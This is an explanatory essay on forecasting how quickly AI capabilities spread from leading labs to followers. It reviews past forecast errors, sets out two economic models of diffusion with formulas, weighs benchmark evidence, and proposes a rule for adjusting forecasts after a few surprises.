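People who believe in a bias can point to plausible reasons for it. One is that forecasters extrapolate computer chips and neglect algorithms. The clearest example comes from forecasts of when AI will match people, which Astral Codex Ten reviewed in 2026. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of it, implied that effective training computation, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of its use, would grow 3.6-fold per year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. They had put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Correcting that one number gives

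3.6 × (3.0 / 1.3) ≈ 8.3,

which closes most of the gap.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an old model halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for more general AI. She said she had spent the least time on this part of her forecasting model.

That counts as a single error, however, because Davidson built on Cotra's work. It also concerns training, and nobody has shown that Carlini's readers overestimated prices for the same reason. Appenzeller and Altman extrapolated prices directly, which automatically included algorithmic progress, but their tenfold rule overestimated how fast prices would fall for older levels of ability.

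Forecasters may also overestimate how well secrecy and a shortage of chips protect the leaders. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and American rules restricted DeepSeek's access to chips, but DeepSeek still released R1 four months after o1. However, DeepSeek had thousands of good chips, so R1 doesn't show what a developer with very few could do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help disproportionately when computing is plentiful. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example of the second kind, with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale. If many future advances are like that, a chip shortage will be a bigger barrier than R1 suggested. Chinese developers' delays in November 2026 are early evidence of this.

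Finally, people may watch the leading labs and overlook the followers. The Manifold trader who nearly described R1 in advance, for example, had been following DeepSeek's results closely. But low odds on followers have usually been correct on questions about which lab will come first. Inattention also can't explain much after R1, because every new DeepSeek or Moonshot model made headlines by then, and Kimi K3 still surprised Washington.

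Enthusiasts for open models have made the opposite mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expected open-source AI to be unbeatable by the end of 2025. Late that year, traders on Manifold put the chance that he had been right at about 1%.

### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

If there is no proven bias to correct for, a forecaster needs a theory of what drives diffusion. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the fact that money buys more AI every year. If a developer spends i dollars on training, its model's performance is

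p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level. In 2017, for example, it cost over $1,000 to train a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, and in 2021 it cost $5. A performance effect lets everyone, including the leaders, get more for the same money. Capabilities therefore spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

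The theory doesn't give a lag in months, but one follows from it with a few assumptions. Suppose the leader spends k times as much as the follower, both budgets stay constant, and each dollar becomes g times as effective every year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln(k) / ln(g) years.

With k = 10 and g = 3.9, the lag is 20 months, however fast AI improves. If both developers also raise their spending 3.6-fold per year, the lag falls to about 10 months. If only the leader raises its spending, the lag grows by about 11 months every year.

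Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has equal access to new methods and uses only models they have trained themselves. When they relax these assumptions, secrecy lengthens the lag and published weights can remove it. They also expect leaders to lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

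Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, think that something like a ceiling applies much more widely. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. For a model trained with C operations, they use

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Extra computation can shrink the first term but not the second, and each further reduction takes more of it. The "meek" developer in their model always spends $1,000 on training, which initially buys about 10²⁰ operations. The leader starts with the same budget and increases it 3.57-fold per year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold per year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader's advantage after t years is therefore

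0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)),

where 14 is the product of all three growth rates. It peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks.

The same equations also give the lag in time, which behaves very differently.

| Years since equal budgets | Leader's advantage in loss | Age of the leader's model that the $1,000 model matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
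| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

At least for a developer whose budget never grows, the cheap model gets steadily closer to the best one in performance but falls further behind in years, so "convergence" here doesn't mean that the lag will shorten.

Convergence is also slow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell with 95% confidence which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the leader's advantage peaks and only about 30 after ten years.

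For customers who run models instead of training them, the theory predicts much faster convergence, provided that prices fall fast enough. A model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation to train. So if the price of running a model of a given size falls x-fold each year, a fixed budget can run models trained with x² times as much computation. The leaders' training computation grows about fivefold per year, so the customer gains on them only if

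x² > 5, or x > 2.24.

Gundlach and colleagues use x = 9, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's study of token prices, which is easily fast enough for the customer to gain on the leaders. The 5- to 10-fold fall in task costs would be too. But Zhu's price series for January 2025 to July 2026 fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold per year, which leaves the customer roughly level with the leaders or falling behind.

### What the record supports

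Both theories predict that the price of a fixed capability will fall, and it has. Pilz and colleagues' account also fits the high price of flagship models, because it explains why leaders would keep spending more. Meta's models illustrate the diminishing returns in the other theory. Muse Wonder scored only eight points more than Muse Ember but cost about 50 times as much per task.

The evidence on the lag suggests that the leaders stay ahead overall while other developers catch up on easier tests. The United Nations University, summarizing Stanford's AI Index, reports that six American and Chinese developers were within 25 points of each other on the Arena in March 2026. With a 25-point gap, users would prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time. But the leaders remained far ahead on private coding tests and hacking tests, and Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight gap was 7 points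 in October 2025 and 8 points in 2026. We would expect this pattern if the Arena and older exams have a ceiling that harder tasks lack.

The record doesn't test either theory cleanly. Developers like Moonshot don't have small budgets, and they can copy methods or distill models instead of waiting for training to get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive. The gap between cheap models and the best ones narrowed on one exam, but the gap for small open models of a fixed size stayed constant or widened. The researchers are also unsure whether their theory holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, such as R1, because these models don't just imitate a fixed body of human text. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) nevertheless restated the convergence argument in a policy brief in January.

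### How far to adjust a forecast

A forecaster can still learn something from a handful of past errors, as long as the correction is smaller than the errors themselves. A simple rule is

new estimate = old estimate × r^(n / (n + 4)),

where n is the number of independent events and r is the typical ratio of outcome to forecast. The 4 is a judgment. It assumes that ordinary luck throws forecasts off by a factor of about 2 and that a shared bias, if there is one, is about half that size on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks a large bias more plausible should use a smaller number.

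For the lag, there are two main events. Epoch AI's 12 months became four with R1, a ratio of 0.33. Sentinel's eight months became seven with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a ratio of 0.88. The geometric mean is 0.54, and with n = 2 the exponent is one third, so the multiplier is

0.54^(1/3) ≈ 0.81.

A forecaster who still uses the one-year figure should therefore shorten it to about 10 months. Correcting for the full average error would shorten it to 6.5 months, and correcting for R1 alone to 4 months.

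A forecaster who starts from the six to eight months measured in early 2026 should not multiply by 0.54, because those measurements already include everything that happened after R1. Applying the correction to seven months would count the same surprise twice and give less than four months. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight releases on record, took longer than that to match Fable 5.

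There is even less evidence on price forecasts, because only Carlini's readers gave numerical estimates for a fixed capability. Their estimates seem to have been 5 to 10 times too high. If a sevenfold error is taken as typical, with n = 1, the rule lowers an intuitive guess of $1 to 68 cents. This correction also shouldn't be applied to extrapolations from a measured price trend. The age of the capability is a bigger concern there, since prices fall fastest when it is new.

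Epoch AI's review includes a case of forecasters overcorrecting. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low. Forecasts made after the announcement were about 10% too high. The increase was in the right direction but about a third larger than it should have been.
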